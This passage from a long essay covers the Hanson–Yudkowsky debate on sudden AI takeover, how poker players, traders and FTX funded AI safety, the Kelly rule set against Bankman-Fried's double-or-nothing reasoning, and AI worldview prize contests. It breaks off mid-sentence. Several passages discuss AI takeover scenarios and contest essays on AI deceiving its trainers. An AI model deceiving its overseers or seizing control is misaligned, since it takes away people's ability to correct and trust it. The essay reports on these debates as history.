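Hanson and Yudkowsky found it strange that they had argued for a month without agreeing, because both knew a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. The theorem concerns two ideal Bayesian reasoners who start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence. If their credences in some claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

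An ideal reasoner's credence is itself evidence. In a post called "The Mechanics of Disagreement", Yudkowsky illustrated this with a coin that has already landed. Ann has evidence that favors heads by 4 to 1, so she says the probability of heads is 80%. Ben hears this, adds independent evidence of his own and says 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. Ann can work out that Ben's evidence favors tails by 12 to 1, since 4 × 1/12 = 1/3, so she should now say 25% too.

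Now suppose Ben thinks Ann overrates her evidence and counts it as only 2 to 1 for heads. His answer of 25% then reflects evidence of 6 to 1 for tails. If Ann knows this and still trusts her own figure of 4 to 1, her odds on heads are 4 to 6, or 40%, while Ben stays at 25%. Their disagreement is now mainly about how far to trust Ann.

The theorem's conditions held only in part:

- **Common knowledge.** Each man knew that the other disagreed, but Yudkowsky's "over 10%" was Hanson's reading of him. The vagueness alone would not excuse them, because common knowledge that one credence is below 1% and the other above 10% is also impossible. With a shared prior, both sets of credences must average out to the same probability across all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open. But each man also complained that the other had misunderstood his argument, so they were some way from common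 knowledge.
- **A common prior.** Haggstrom saw no compelling reason to call two people irrational merely because they began with different priors, as long as nobody can say which prior is correct. Hanson and Yudkowsky had spent years on different subjects and brought different expectations about minds and economies.
- **Ideal reasoning.** Neither claimed it. Yudkowsky wrote that rationalists should not fully trust even themselves, and that arguments over who is more biased trail off into "psychoanalysis and noise".

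The theorem made both men look for the source of their dispute, though it could not show who was wrong, or even that either had reasoned badly from his own starting point. By early December they had narrowed the dispute to how much of intelligence comes from a few deep insights, and whether one team could keep those insights to itself. Yudkowsky also saw a danger in explaining a disagreement by the other side's faults, because creationists can explain their disagreement with scientists the same way.

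### Numbers without a wager

Hanson and Yudkowsky put numbers on several parts of the dispute:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that one hand-coded AI suddenly becomes overwhelmingly powerful | Under 1% | Over 10%, as Hanson read him |
| Speed of the change | World economy doubles every week to month | One AI takes off, perhaps in a week, perhaps in two years |
| Growth needed for a takeover | More than a factor of 10^20 | A factor of 10^2 to 10^6 from the critical point to nanotechnology, then more |
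| Major insights still missing | Very many, mostly small | About ten |

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky proposed a bet on the outcome in the posts where they set out and summed up their positions, although Hanson had campaigned for years to settle scientific questions by betting. Their credences were far enough apart that both could have expected to profit from a bet. For example, Yudkowsky could have paid Hanson $5 for a promise of $100 if a sudden takeover happened. At a credence of 10%, Yudkowsky would have expected to gain $5, and at 1%, Hanson would have expected to gain $4.

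But the event might be most of a century away, and Yudkowsky, like anyone who bets on extinction, would have had trouble collecting if he won. A workable bet needed an earlier event on which the two theories differed, and Yudkowsky's theory made few predictions with dates. He wrote that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce quantitative predictions, and he later objected to invented probabilities in general. He also said he would not bet against someone who extended the trend line to predict whether Moore's law would hold until 2015. He found a nearer test, the mathematics olympiad, only in his later dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

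Hanson suggested that if the main danger was that some project leaders would underestimate the risk, a prediction market might produce a consensus they would believe. Yudkowsky replied that caution would not be enough, because nobody yet had the mathematics needed to keep an AI's values fixed while it rewrote itself.

### The rematch at Jane Street

On June 29, 2011, the two debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson argued against it. Yudkowsky told the audience that it was "rather embarrassing" for two people who knew Aumann's theorem to be there.

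On secrecy, Yudkowsky pointed out that trading firms don't share their best ideas with competitors. He guessed that Jane Street, which hosted the debate, used its own programming language, but someone in the audience corrected him, saying the language was merely esoteric. Hanson said that a firm with its own tools gets tools that suit it better but has fewer people to improve them. He added that Silicon Valley companies accept leaks of their own secrets because they benefit from everyone else's.

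The audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky's side before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson's afterwards. Hanson said, "Good. You should be undecided," when the moderator reported that many more people were now undecided.

Hanson "won" in that his share of the votes rose from 47% to 51%. He wrote a few days later that the result probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates. He had "won" a debate against the economist Bryan Caplan in the same way, when he started 42 to 10 behind and finished 25 to 20 behind. The vote on the debate with Yudkowsky is hard to interpret for other reasons. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, and the totals don't show how many changed sides and how many didn't vote again. The motion was also much weaker than the claim that had divided the speakers. Someone could accept that the first movers in AI would do better than the first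 factory owners and still give a basement takeover less than a 1% chance. Although the audience worked at a trading firm, the organizers collected votes for and against rather than probabilities, so a person who was 55% sure counted the same as one who was 99% sure.

### What later AI did to the two positions

Both men misjudged how developers would build powerful AI. Hanson thought emulated brains were more likely to come first, and accepted the view of most older AI researchers that direct programming was many decades from success. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI trained on data has become highly capable. Hanson also spoke well of Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Language models have learned far more than Cyc ever held, using a fairly simple general method. That favors Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence is the ability to learn rather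 than a store of facts.

Yudkowsky expected the breakthrough to come from deep insight, in a design that would need less data than a person does. At Jane Street he mocked people who were impressed by neural networks because they didn't understand how the networks worked. Developers later made neural networks powerful largely by enlarging them and training them on enormous amounts of text, and they still understand the results poorly. This required big companies with huge computing budgets rather than a project in a basement. The AI in his takeover story also predicts how proteins fold, a problem that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program that can't improve itself, largely solved in 2020.

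Yudkowsky admitted in 2017 that deep learning had advanced faster than he had argued. DeepMind's Go programs had surprised him, and he wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of their progress. He still counted the programs as evidence for his side, because AlphaGo Zero had surpassed earlier programs within days by playing against itself, without studying human games. He said reality had turned out more extreme than his own position. Hanson replied that success at one narrow task was weak evidence about general intelligence. Later language models partly undercut that objection, since a single model can write, program and do mathematics.

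Hanson expected that no single project would leave the rest behind, and so far he has been right. Methods have spread quickly between companies through papers, departing staff and imitation, and rivals have usually matched a leading model within months. Yudkowsky's prediction, however, was about what happens once an AI can improve itself better than its makers can. Hanson's theory predicts a close race before that point, but Yudkowsky's doesn't rule one out.

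## Poker players, traders and FTX as funders of AI safety

By the mid-2010s, some professional poker players and traders were funding research on AI risk. The poker players gave through their own organization. Traders gave individually, and a few left finance to work in the field. Sam Bankman-Fried, also a trader, later promised far more than all the others.

### Raising for Effective Giving

The Swiss philosopher Adriano Mannino wanted people to give to the charities that reduce the most suffering for the money. Some newspapers objected to ranking charities and thought every altruistic effort deserved equal praise, according to *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities* (Goldstein, 2014). Mannino went looking for people who had money, understood rankings and were a little coldhearted. Liv Boeree, a professional poker player who once won $1.6 million in a tournament, had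 begun asking her colleagues what they were contributing to the world. Friends introduced the two, and Boeree says Mannino "completely sold" her over dinner in Switzerland.

According to the EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving*, Boeree and three other professionals, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber, founded Raising for Effective Giving (REG) in 2014. Players who joined promised to donate at least 2% of their winnings. Martin Jacobson wore a REG patch on his sleeve when he won that year's world championship. Boeree disagreed with people who said that mathematics cannot be applied to lives, and argued that refusing to apply it leads to bad decisions.

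REG first became known for recommending bed nets and deworming medicine, but it soon raised money for AI safety too. In December 2015 a poker player called Ferruell, who had started among Russian players, was matching donations to MIRI through REG's website. MIRI (2015) reported that he would match up to $50,000, of which roughly $30,000 had already come in. MIRI was then planning to spend about $1.8 million a year.

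In an interview with Zhang (2016), *The poker pro who wants to save the world*, Boeree argued that poker is a poor guide to how much risk to take when giving. Poker players spread their risks because a player who stakes everything on one good bet may have nothing left to play with. A donor, she said, does better to give everything to the single charity with the highest expected impact. This is sound advice for someone whose gift is small compared with what everyone else gives, because other donors will still be funding other charities if that one fails. It is much worse advice for a donor who supplies a large part of a field's money, because nobody else can make up the loss.

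### How much the poker money mattered

The players' largest gift to MIRI grew out of a drive that the tournament player Dan Smith had started a year earlier. In November 2016 Smith tweeted that he would match $175,000 in donations to a list of charities. PokerGO News' *Smith scores seven figures for charity* reports that the brothers Martin and Tom Crowley then added $1,050,000, and that the drive raised $1.7 million in total. The Crowleys had made their money at daily fantasy sports, in which people pick teams of real athletes and bet on their statistics.

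In December 2017 Smith and the Crowleys, working with REG, offered to match $1 million in gifts to ten organizations. MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017) lists four that worked on global health and development, three on bail or criminal justice, two on animal welfare, and MIRI itself, the only one concerned with global catastrophic risk. The players capped MIRI's share at $300,000, which donors used up within two weeks. MIRI raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors in that month's drive, and the match supplied about 12% of it.

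Holders of cryptocurrency gave much more. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $763,970, and Christian Calderon, a cryptocurrency enthusiast, gave $367,575. Cryptocurrency made up 66% of the drive, and this figure includes the match, because the players paid in cryptocurrency too. Without the match it was still about 54%. The players' matches compare with some of MIRI's larger gifts from cryptocurrency holders and from Open Philanthropy as follows:

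| Donor | Date | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ferruell (poker) | 2015 | Up to $50,000 |
| Smith and the Crowleys (poker and fantasy sports) | December 2017 | $300,000 |
| Players in Smith's next drive | 2018 | $229,000 |
| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | May 2017 | $1.01 million |
| Open Philanthropy (foundation) | October 2017 | $1.25 million |
| Vitalik Buterin (cryptocurrency) | December 2017 | $763,970 |
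| Open Philanthropy | 2020 | About $7.7 million |
| The same anonymous investor | 2021 | $15.6 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | 2021 | $4.4 million |

The three poker matches total less than $600,000. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes the anonymous investor's second gift, which was about 27 times that total.

However, the players' donations were more dependable than those in cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, and MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports that cryptocurrency's share of donations dropped to about 6% and the total raised to $951,817. The players' match fell only from $300,000 to $229,000, almost a quarter of the 2018 total. Part of the matching money came from Tom Crowley, who had promised half his winnings from the DraftKings fantasy sports championship. He won the tournament and added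 $1.127 million to the pool for all the charities.

The surplus from 2017 also let MIRI grow sooner. MIRI spent about $3.5 million in 2018, up from $2.1 million the year before, and MIRI (2018) says it had not expected to spend so much until 2019. It used much of the extra money to recruit more widely. The poker players paid for some of this, but Buterin, the anonymous investor and Open Philanthropy paid for more.

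A matching offer can also look more effective than it is, since many of the people whose gifts it matches would have given anyway. REG's parent body, the Effective Altruism Foundation, tried to allow for this in its *Review of fundraising activities of EAF in 2018* (2019). The 2018 drive raised about $5.4 million, half from the players and other matchers and half from the public. The foundation took credit for all the matchers' money, on the grounds that they had learned about effective altruism from REG, but for only about a fifth of the public's money. For donors it knew nothing about, it assumed that the match had caused just 10% of the gift.

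Some effective altruists nevertheless saw REG as a way to multiply donations. Dickens, a donor who published his reasoning on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought MIRI had the strongest case for an extraordinarily high impact but ranked REG above it, because a dollar to REG produced more than a dollar for MIRI and for an animal charity. The 2018 figures support this for charities in general. REG cost about $68,500 to run that year and took credit for $3.25 million from the drive. For AI safety alone, the return was much lower. The $229,000 match for MIRI was a little over three times REG's costs. The foundation estimated that REG's staff could have earned and donated $150,000 in other jobs, and if that is counted as a cost, the match was only slightly more than the total.

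Most of the players' money went to causes other than AI. In 2018 they first offered $940,000 for charities with near-term aims and $200,000 for MIRI and REG together. Smith's Double Up Drive still runs and has moved $29.9 million to charities since 2014.

### Traders as donors and researchers

Jane Street, the trading firm that hosted the 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, supplied both people and money. Andrew Critch, whom MIRI hired as a research fellow in 2015, had worked there. LittleSis, a database of the connections of influential people, also lists him at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to nonprofits. The fund's donors are Buterin, Craig Falls of Jane Street, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. MIRI's *Top Contributors* credits the fund with giving $3.4 million by April 2026, but it is unclear how much of this came from Falls.

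Smaller gifts came from other people in the same professions. Zvi Mowshowitz, the former sports bettor, gave MIRI about $25,000, and Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, gave about $132,000. *Five years of donating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the donations of its writer, who earned part of the money at Jane Street, now works in AI safety and gives to AI causes. The writer finds it rather unfair that the economy "ludicrously rewards specific mathematical skills" and is keener to donate because of it.

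There is little sign that these donors taught the field to think in probabilities. Hanson had proposed his markets about 25 years before REG existed, and he and Yudkowsky were exchanging probability estimates in 2008, when MIRI had no funding from poker players. It is more likely that people who were used to odds gave to the field because they liked how it talked. Mannino approached poker players because they already liked rankings.

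Gamblers and traders were in the habit of deciding how much to stake, which the AI risk debate had hardly done. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how likely a catastrophe was, and effective altruists compared expected values, but neither a probability nor an expected value is enough to determine how much of one's money to put on a good bet. Smith told PokerGO News that skill at gambling is "not close to enough" for success. Professionals also have to stake the right share of their bankroll, the money they set aside for play, or a run of bad luck will end the career of even a very good player. Boeree had argued that donors could ignore this rule, and Bankman-Fried went further by applying her reasoning to a fortune.

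### Bankman-Fried and the repeated coin flip

Bankman-Fried traded at Jane Street before he founded Alameda Research and then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. He meant to earn as much as he could and give most of it away. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded on January 6, 2022, he said that Jane Street's job interviews often resembled games because games make people act on rough probabilities when they can't calculate everything. He thought much of his success came from putting numbers on messy things. He described utilitarian ethics in much the same way, saying "you turn things into numbers, and you decide which number is the biggest."

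In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society, caring only about the expected value and not the spread of outcomes. Bankman-Fried said, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

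Bankman-Fried first asked whether the second Earth would be in a separate universe, because otherwise people might have colonized it anyway and it would add no value. He also asked how anyone could know the odds were real. He then set those doubts aside and accepted the hypothetical. Cowen said this would lead him into nonexistence by way of the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a game with infinite expected value that nobody would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

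Bankman-Fried never quite said "I would play", and he was discussing a thought experiment, not his company. But he defended repeated play when Cowen pressed him, and named no point at which he would stop. He admitted that expected value becomes very confusing when some outcomes are infinite.

A smaller version of the game illustrates the risk he was accepting. Suppose a player starts with $100 and stakes everything on each round, with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. The expected amount grows by 2% a round, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so after ten rounds it is 1.02^10 × $100, or about $122. But the player keeps anything only by winning all ten rounds, which has a probability of 0.51^10, or about 0.12%. About one player in 840 ends up with $102,400, and the rest end up with nothing.

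Professional gamblers commonly size such bets by the Kelly rule, named after John Kelly, who published it in 1956 while working at Bell Labs. A player who stakes a fraction f of their money multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over many rounds, the logarithm of the player's money grows at an average rate per round of

0.51 × ln(1 + f) + 0.49 × ln(1 − f).

This rate is highest when 0.51/(1 + f) = 0.49/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. The rule therefore says to stake 2% of one's money each time. If f is 1, the second term is minus infinity, because a single loss ends the game. The two ways of playing compare as follows after ten rounds:

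| | Stake everything | Stake 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected amount | $121.90 | $100.40 |
| Median amount | $0 | $99.80 |
| Worst outcome | $0 | $81.70 |
| Chance of having nothing left | 99.88% | 0% |

The Kelly player gains almost nothing in ten rounds. At this rate, a typical player needs about 3,500 rounds to double their money, so a 51% bet is poor for anyone who wants to avoid going broke.

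The Kelly rule maximizes the growth of money over a long series of bets, which someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to aim for, so it doesn't prove that Bankman-Fried was wrong. Altruists also have a respectable argument for taking more risk than other people, because a second million dollars may buy almost as many bed nets as the first, even though it would add much less to one person's comfort. If 10,000 donors with $1 million each played ten rounds independently, about a dozen would end up with roughly $1 billion each, and together the donors would probably have more than the $10 billion they started with.

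That argument holds only if there are many independent players, and Cowen's game has only one Earth. It also holds only if each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he could see billions of dollars a year being spent extremely effectively, but also that effective altruists would have to invent new ways to spend money before they could use all the money they were going to have. If so, doubling the movement's money would not double the good it did, while losing the money would end projects already under way.

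Another difficulty is that the advice has no stopping point. After 100 rounds the expected amount is about seven times the original stake, but the chance of having anything left is about 1 in 10^29. Each extra round raises the expected amount, yet a player who follows the advice forever is certain to lose everything, so even someone who accepts risk neutrality needs a plan for when to stop.

The player's estimate of the odds also has to be right. If the true chance of winning is 49% instead of 51%, staking everything in each of ten rounds lowers the expected amount by 18% instead of raising it by 22%, and under the Kelly rule the player should stake nothing. Few people can tell 49% from 51% in a new market. Nate Silver, who interviewed Bankman-Fried several times for his book, told Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, that Bankman-Fried was "terrible at risk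 assessment" as well as "willing to gamble it all", and that he had not recognized that Bitcoin might fall.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Alameda had lost heavily on cryptocurrency, and Bankman-Fried had covered the losses with FTX customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The same month, Cowen reprinted part of his exchange with Bankman-Fried in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution.

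Within days of the bankruptcy, Tsipursky (2022) presented the double-or-nothing answer as the philosophy that brought FTX down. The answer fits another remark by Bankman-Fried, recalled by Silver, that anyone unwilling to risk ruining their life was a wimp. But an answer to a puzzle about two Earths is weak evidence of why someone took customers' deposits. Maximizing expected value doesn't require gambling with other people's money without asking them, and an honest calculation would have included the harm to the customers and to every cause he supported.

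Other writers blamed a wider culture. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin mentions Vipul Naik's view that effective altruists put too much effort into encouraging young people to take risks such as starting companies. Constantin took the case as a reason to work out what is true about risk and expected value, but she did not want people to stop taking calculated risks, using probabilities or pursuing ambitious goals.

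### The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

Bankman-Fried told Cowen in January 2022 that pandemic preparedness was the cause he had been thinking about most. The FTX Future Fund, his main grant-maker for work on humanity's long-term prospects, also made AI a high priority. Its staff worried that they were making very large grants based on judgments that outsiders had hardly examined. On September 23, 2022, they offered to pay people who could change the staff's minds about those judgments.

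The offer appears in an announcement by Beckstead, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, published his credences in three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he meant roughly AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The fund would pay $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of his credences to a stated threshold:

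| Claim | Credence | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

Prizes ranged from $15,000 to $1.5 million, with larger amounts for larger changes to the fund's views. The fund also offered $200,000 for the best reference work, a prize open to people who agreed with Beckstead. Because entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake, the fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters to look for deserving entries it had passed over. Beckstead pointed out that superforecasters had proved themselves only on short-range questions, and he compared them to a lay jury.

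Beckstead wrote in the announcement that the percentages were "fair betting odds", at which he would be about equally happy to take either side, and not the output of a detailed, well-confirmed model. Meeting the thresholds required a moderate amount of evidence. Going from 15% to 35% means multiplying the odds by about 3, and going from 60% to 30% means dividing them by 3.5. The other changes need factors between 2.2 and 3.3. In decibans, the unit of evidence Turing's section used at Bletchley Park, all of the changes are between 3.5 and 5.5. The hard part was finding evidence that Beckstead had not already taken into account, since he had read most of the well-known arguments.

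Readers raised several objections in the comments. Someone who thought the fund was right about AI but working on the wrong part of the problem could not win a prize, although the announcement named this as a possible mistake. One reader noted that lowering the estimated cost of making AI safe by a factor of ten would change the value of a grant as much as lowering the estimated risk from 15% to 1.5%, and would be much easier to argue for. The fund replied that it had wanted to start with something fairly straightforward to explain and judge.

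Another reader pointed out that an analysis confirming Beckstead's numbers could be just as useful, because a grant-maker that is surer of its beliefs can spend more of its money now. Others worried that the money would tempt entrants to argue themselves into extreme views. One feared that entrants would not know Beckstead's real reasons and would attack arguments he did not hold, and that the fund would then wrongly take the lack of a winner as support for his numbers.

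Two objections concerned the betting odds. A bet on extinction has no payout, so it was unclear what odds on it could mean. The fund replied that one should roughly imagine an observer betting from outside the world. The estimate could also affect the outcome, because if the fund concluded that the risk was high, it would spend more on reducing it, and the risk would fall.

A deeper weakness of the Worldview Prize was that it rewarded people for impressing insiders, which was Hanson's complaint about academic careers. A trader in one of Hanson's markets ultimately profits only if a claim turns out as they expected, but an essayist could collect $500,000 for moving Beckstead's credence in the wrong direction. The fund could hardly have waited until 2070 to judge the entries, and the superforecasters offered some protection against its biases. But they too would be judging whether an argument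 was persuasive, not whether it was true.

Readers set up play-money prediction markets on whether anyone would win a prize, but nobody had the chance because FTX failed seven weeks after the announcement. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably not be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation in the field, took over the idea of the Future Fund's prize within days. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) promised on November 21 that work written for that prize would be eligible. The contest opened in March 2023 with two questions: the chance of AGI by 2043, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070.

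Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in total, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. A top prize was one-thirtieth of the Future Fund's maximum. The rules addressed some of the earlier complaints. A panel of employees judged the essays, and their names were kept secret so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs. Their credences ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the assessment and clarifying the concepts for 33%, so an essay could do well without reaching any threshold.

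The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners, most of whom gave reasons to expect AI later or to fear it less:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from the bond market, for $50,000. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be higher than they were.
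- Quintin Pope, also for $50,000, argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behavior. Yudkowsky had relied on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees in 2008.
- David Wheaton put the chance that an AI will by default learn to deceive its trainers about its aims at under 1%, and Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from similar past cases. Each won $37,500.
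- Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about each step of an argument affects forecasts of AI risk. Each won $25,000.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament on existential risk, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

The winners' skepticism does not show that the judges became less worried. Open Philanthropy had asked for challenges, so it rewarded people who disagreed with it. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and that another panel might reasonably have chosen other essays. The announcement included no new credences to compare with the ranges published beforehand, and the judges' views apparently changed little. The contest produced useful essays, but it was a poor test of whether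 prizes can correct a funder's beliefs.

### Money and reputation after FTX

In spring 2022, 80,000 Hours (2022) introduced Bankman-Fried to its listeners as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. (Longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future.) By November 17 the organization had added a note above the interview, in which it said it had presented him as a positive example and, "to say the least", no longer endorsed doing so.

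Some organizations lost Future Fund money they had planned to spend, and some had to return grants to FTX's creditors. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity that studies risks from AI and began as a project of REG's parent foundation, made a much smaller budget for 2023 because of a funding shortfall, according to its *Transparency* page. FTX was probably not the only cause of such shortfalls, because cryptocurrencies and technology shares had fallen throughout 2022, leaving other donors poorer too. MIRI was fairly well protected because Alameda's gifts to it had been small and it had sold the tokens from its record 2021 donation before prices fell.

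Part of the money Bankman-Fried put into AI was an investment in Anthropic, an AI company. *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a LessWrong discussion, takes its title from a list of the company's early backers. FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the shares to repay customers, so AI safety charities did not benefit from their rise in value.

Other rich donors eventually more than replaced the money. Tallinn reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he funded $51 million in grants that year. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its drive raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and was followed by $10 million from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. MIRI suspected that a weak cryptocurrency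 market had reduced donations to the drive, since cryptocurrency holders tend to give in boom years. The field still depends on a few rich donors, most of whom made their money from technology companies, so it remains exposed to whatever happens to them.

The damage to effective altruism's reputation has lasted longer. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Next Web (2026) reports that Coefficient expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities. Coefficient's head, Alexander Berger, said that the name "effective altruism" "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point". Bankman-Fried is not responsible for all of that baggage, since the movement had critics before FTX and has made other enemies since, but he gave them a memorable example of someone who talked publicly about expected value and then lost other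 people's money.

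## Bets on the end of the world, 2017 to 2026

Several economists at George Mason University in Virginia, including Robin Hanson, thought that people who argue in public have a duty to bet a little of their own money on their claims. In 2017, Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan made such a bet on the end of the world.

### Betting as a duty

Shortly before the 2012 US election, Nate Silver, who was blogging for *The New York Times*, offered one of his critics a bet. His model made Barack Obama the clear favorite. The newspaper's public editor called the offer inappropriate, but Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tyler Cowen, defended Silver in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). The model implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, and Tabarrok argued that Silver should have been willing to take either side at those odds. He proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's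 salary, choose the side by coin toss, and tell Silver which side he had been on only after the election. Silver would then have had a reason to be accurate and no reason to favor either candidate. Tabarrok called a bet a tax on bullshit because people who don't know what they are talking about lose more by betting than people who do.

Caplan had already written a pledge, Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), which includes the promise "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." Anyone who takes the oath also promises to state probabilities when asked, to declare any reservations before the bet rather than after losing it, and not to shame a losing opponent. Caplan gave a 3% probability that something in the oath was wrong, and a reader asked whether he would offer 32 to 1.

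On Econlib, Caplan later argued that betting turns vague language into specific claims, persuades people who know little to keep quiet, and over the years produces track records that help others decide whom to trust. By then he had won 21 bets in a row, which someone who accepts only bets they have a 95% chance of winning would do about a third of the time. The streak shows that Caplan was good at finding overconfident opponents, but it is weaker evidence of how he would do on a question with no obvious favorite. In 2023 he wrote that Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, would probably beat him on a bet about AI.

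### Objections to the duty

Cowen worried that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied in Econlib (2009) that it would tax only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when criticized. Cowen also doubted that small bets reveal what people believe. He compared them to loyalty to a sports team and thought people reveal more by whom they marry and how they spend their money and time. Tabarrok answered in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that a person has far more beliefs than investments, so nobody can infer most of them from a portfolio. He granted that the economist Noah Smith had once arranged bets with two people so that he could not lose, and that those bets revealed nothing about Smith's beliefs.

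After losing a bet to Caplan about unemployment, Cowen complained that betting locks people into positions and turns the result into a contest for status. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that people who don't bet also root for their own side, and that a bet at least rewards them for being right. This is a good answer to someone who compares bettors with perfectly honest thinkers. But Cowen also complained that Caplan took his win as support for a broad theory that labor markets recover quickly, even though wages had been weak. In *Betting Rules*, a post on his blog Bet On It, Caplan admitted that there were broader questions but said people should be grateful to settle a narrow one.

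Readers of the oath objected that someone who offers to bet on all their opinions will hear mostly from people who know more than they do, and that if betting became common, an expert might argue badly on purpose to attract opponents. Eli Dourado thought refusing a bet was still informative, but in *Some points on betting* he worried that people would repeat conventional views so that nobody would ask them to bet. Hanson, by contrast, had expected betting to protect outsiders like Wegener. Either could happen, since an outsider with savings and a clear prediction gains from a custom of betting, while one with a promising but half-formed idea may prefer to say nothing.

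A given sum is also worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. Hanson's *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, on Overcoming Bias, listed this among the reasons people dislike an offer to bet, because the offer seems to favor whoever has more to stake. Suppose Ann has $2,000 in savings and Ben has $2 million, and each values money by its logarithm, so that doubling their savings is worth the same to both. For an even bet of $1,500, Ann needs a credence of at least 71% to come out ahead, because losing would leave her with $500. Ben needs only slightly more than 50%. Ann's refusal would therefore not show that Ben is more sincere.

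The difference nearly disappears for small bets. At $20, Ann needs a credence of only 50.3%. *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* describes a related result by the economist Matthew Rabin. If someone regularly turned down slightly favorable small bets only because each extra dollar was worth less to them, they would also have to turn down extremely favorable large ones. People who refuse a $20 bet therefore usually have some other reason, such as disliking gambling. But $20 is too little to worry a well-paid professor, so it can be hard to find a stake that both sides can afford and take seriously.

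### Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017

Nobody can collect on a bet after the end of the world, so Caplan, who expects the world to survive, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan paid $100 at once, which Yudkowsky can spend even if he is right. If AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

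Under the bet's terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so survivors in a mineshaft would not count. He also wins if someone who controls an AI deliberately uses it to end the world, because Yudkowsky's prediction concerns AI that nobody controls. Neither can argue that the world has really ended and everyone is living in a simulation. At Yudkowsky's request, Caplan announced that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets.

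### The bet as a loan

It is tempting to read the bet as even odds, since each man stands to gain $100 at the other's expense. Let q be Yudkowsky's credence that AI will end the world by 2030. He expects to repay 200(1 − q) dollars, which is less than the $100 he received only if q is above 50%. But this treats a dollar in 2030 as equal to a dollar in 2017, and Caplan's money was in effect a 13-year loan. The real interest rate r, meaning the rate above inflation, satisfies

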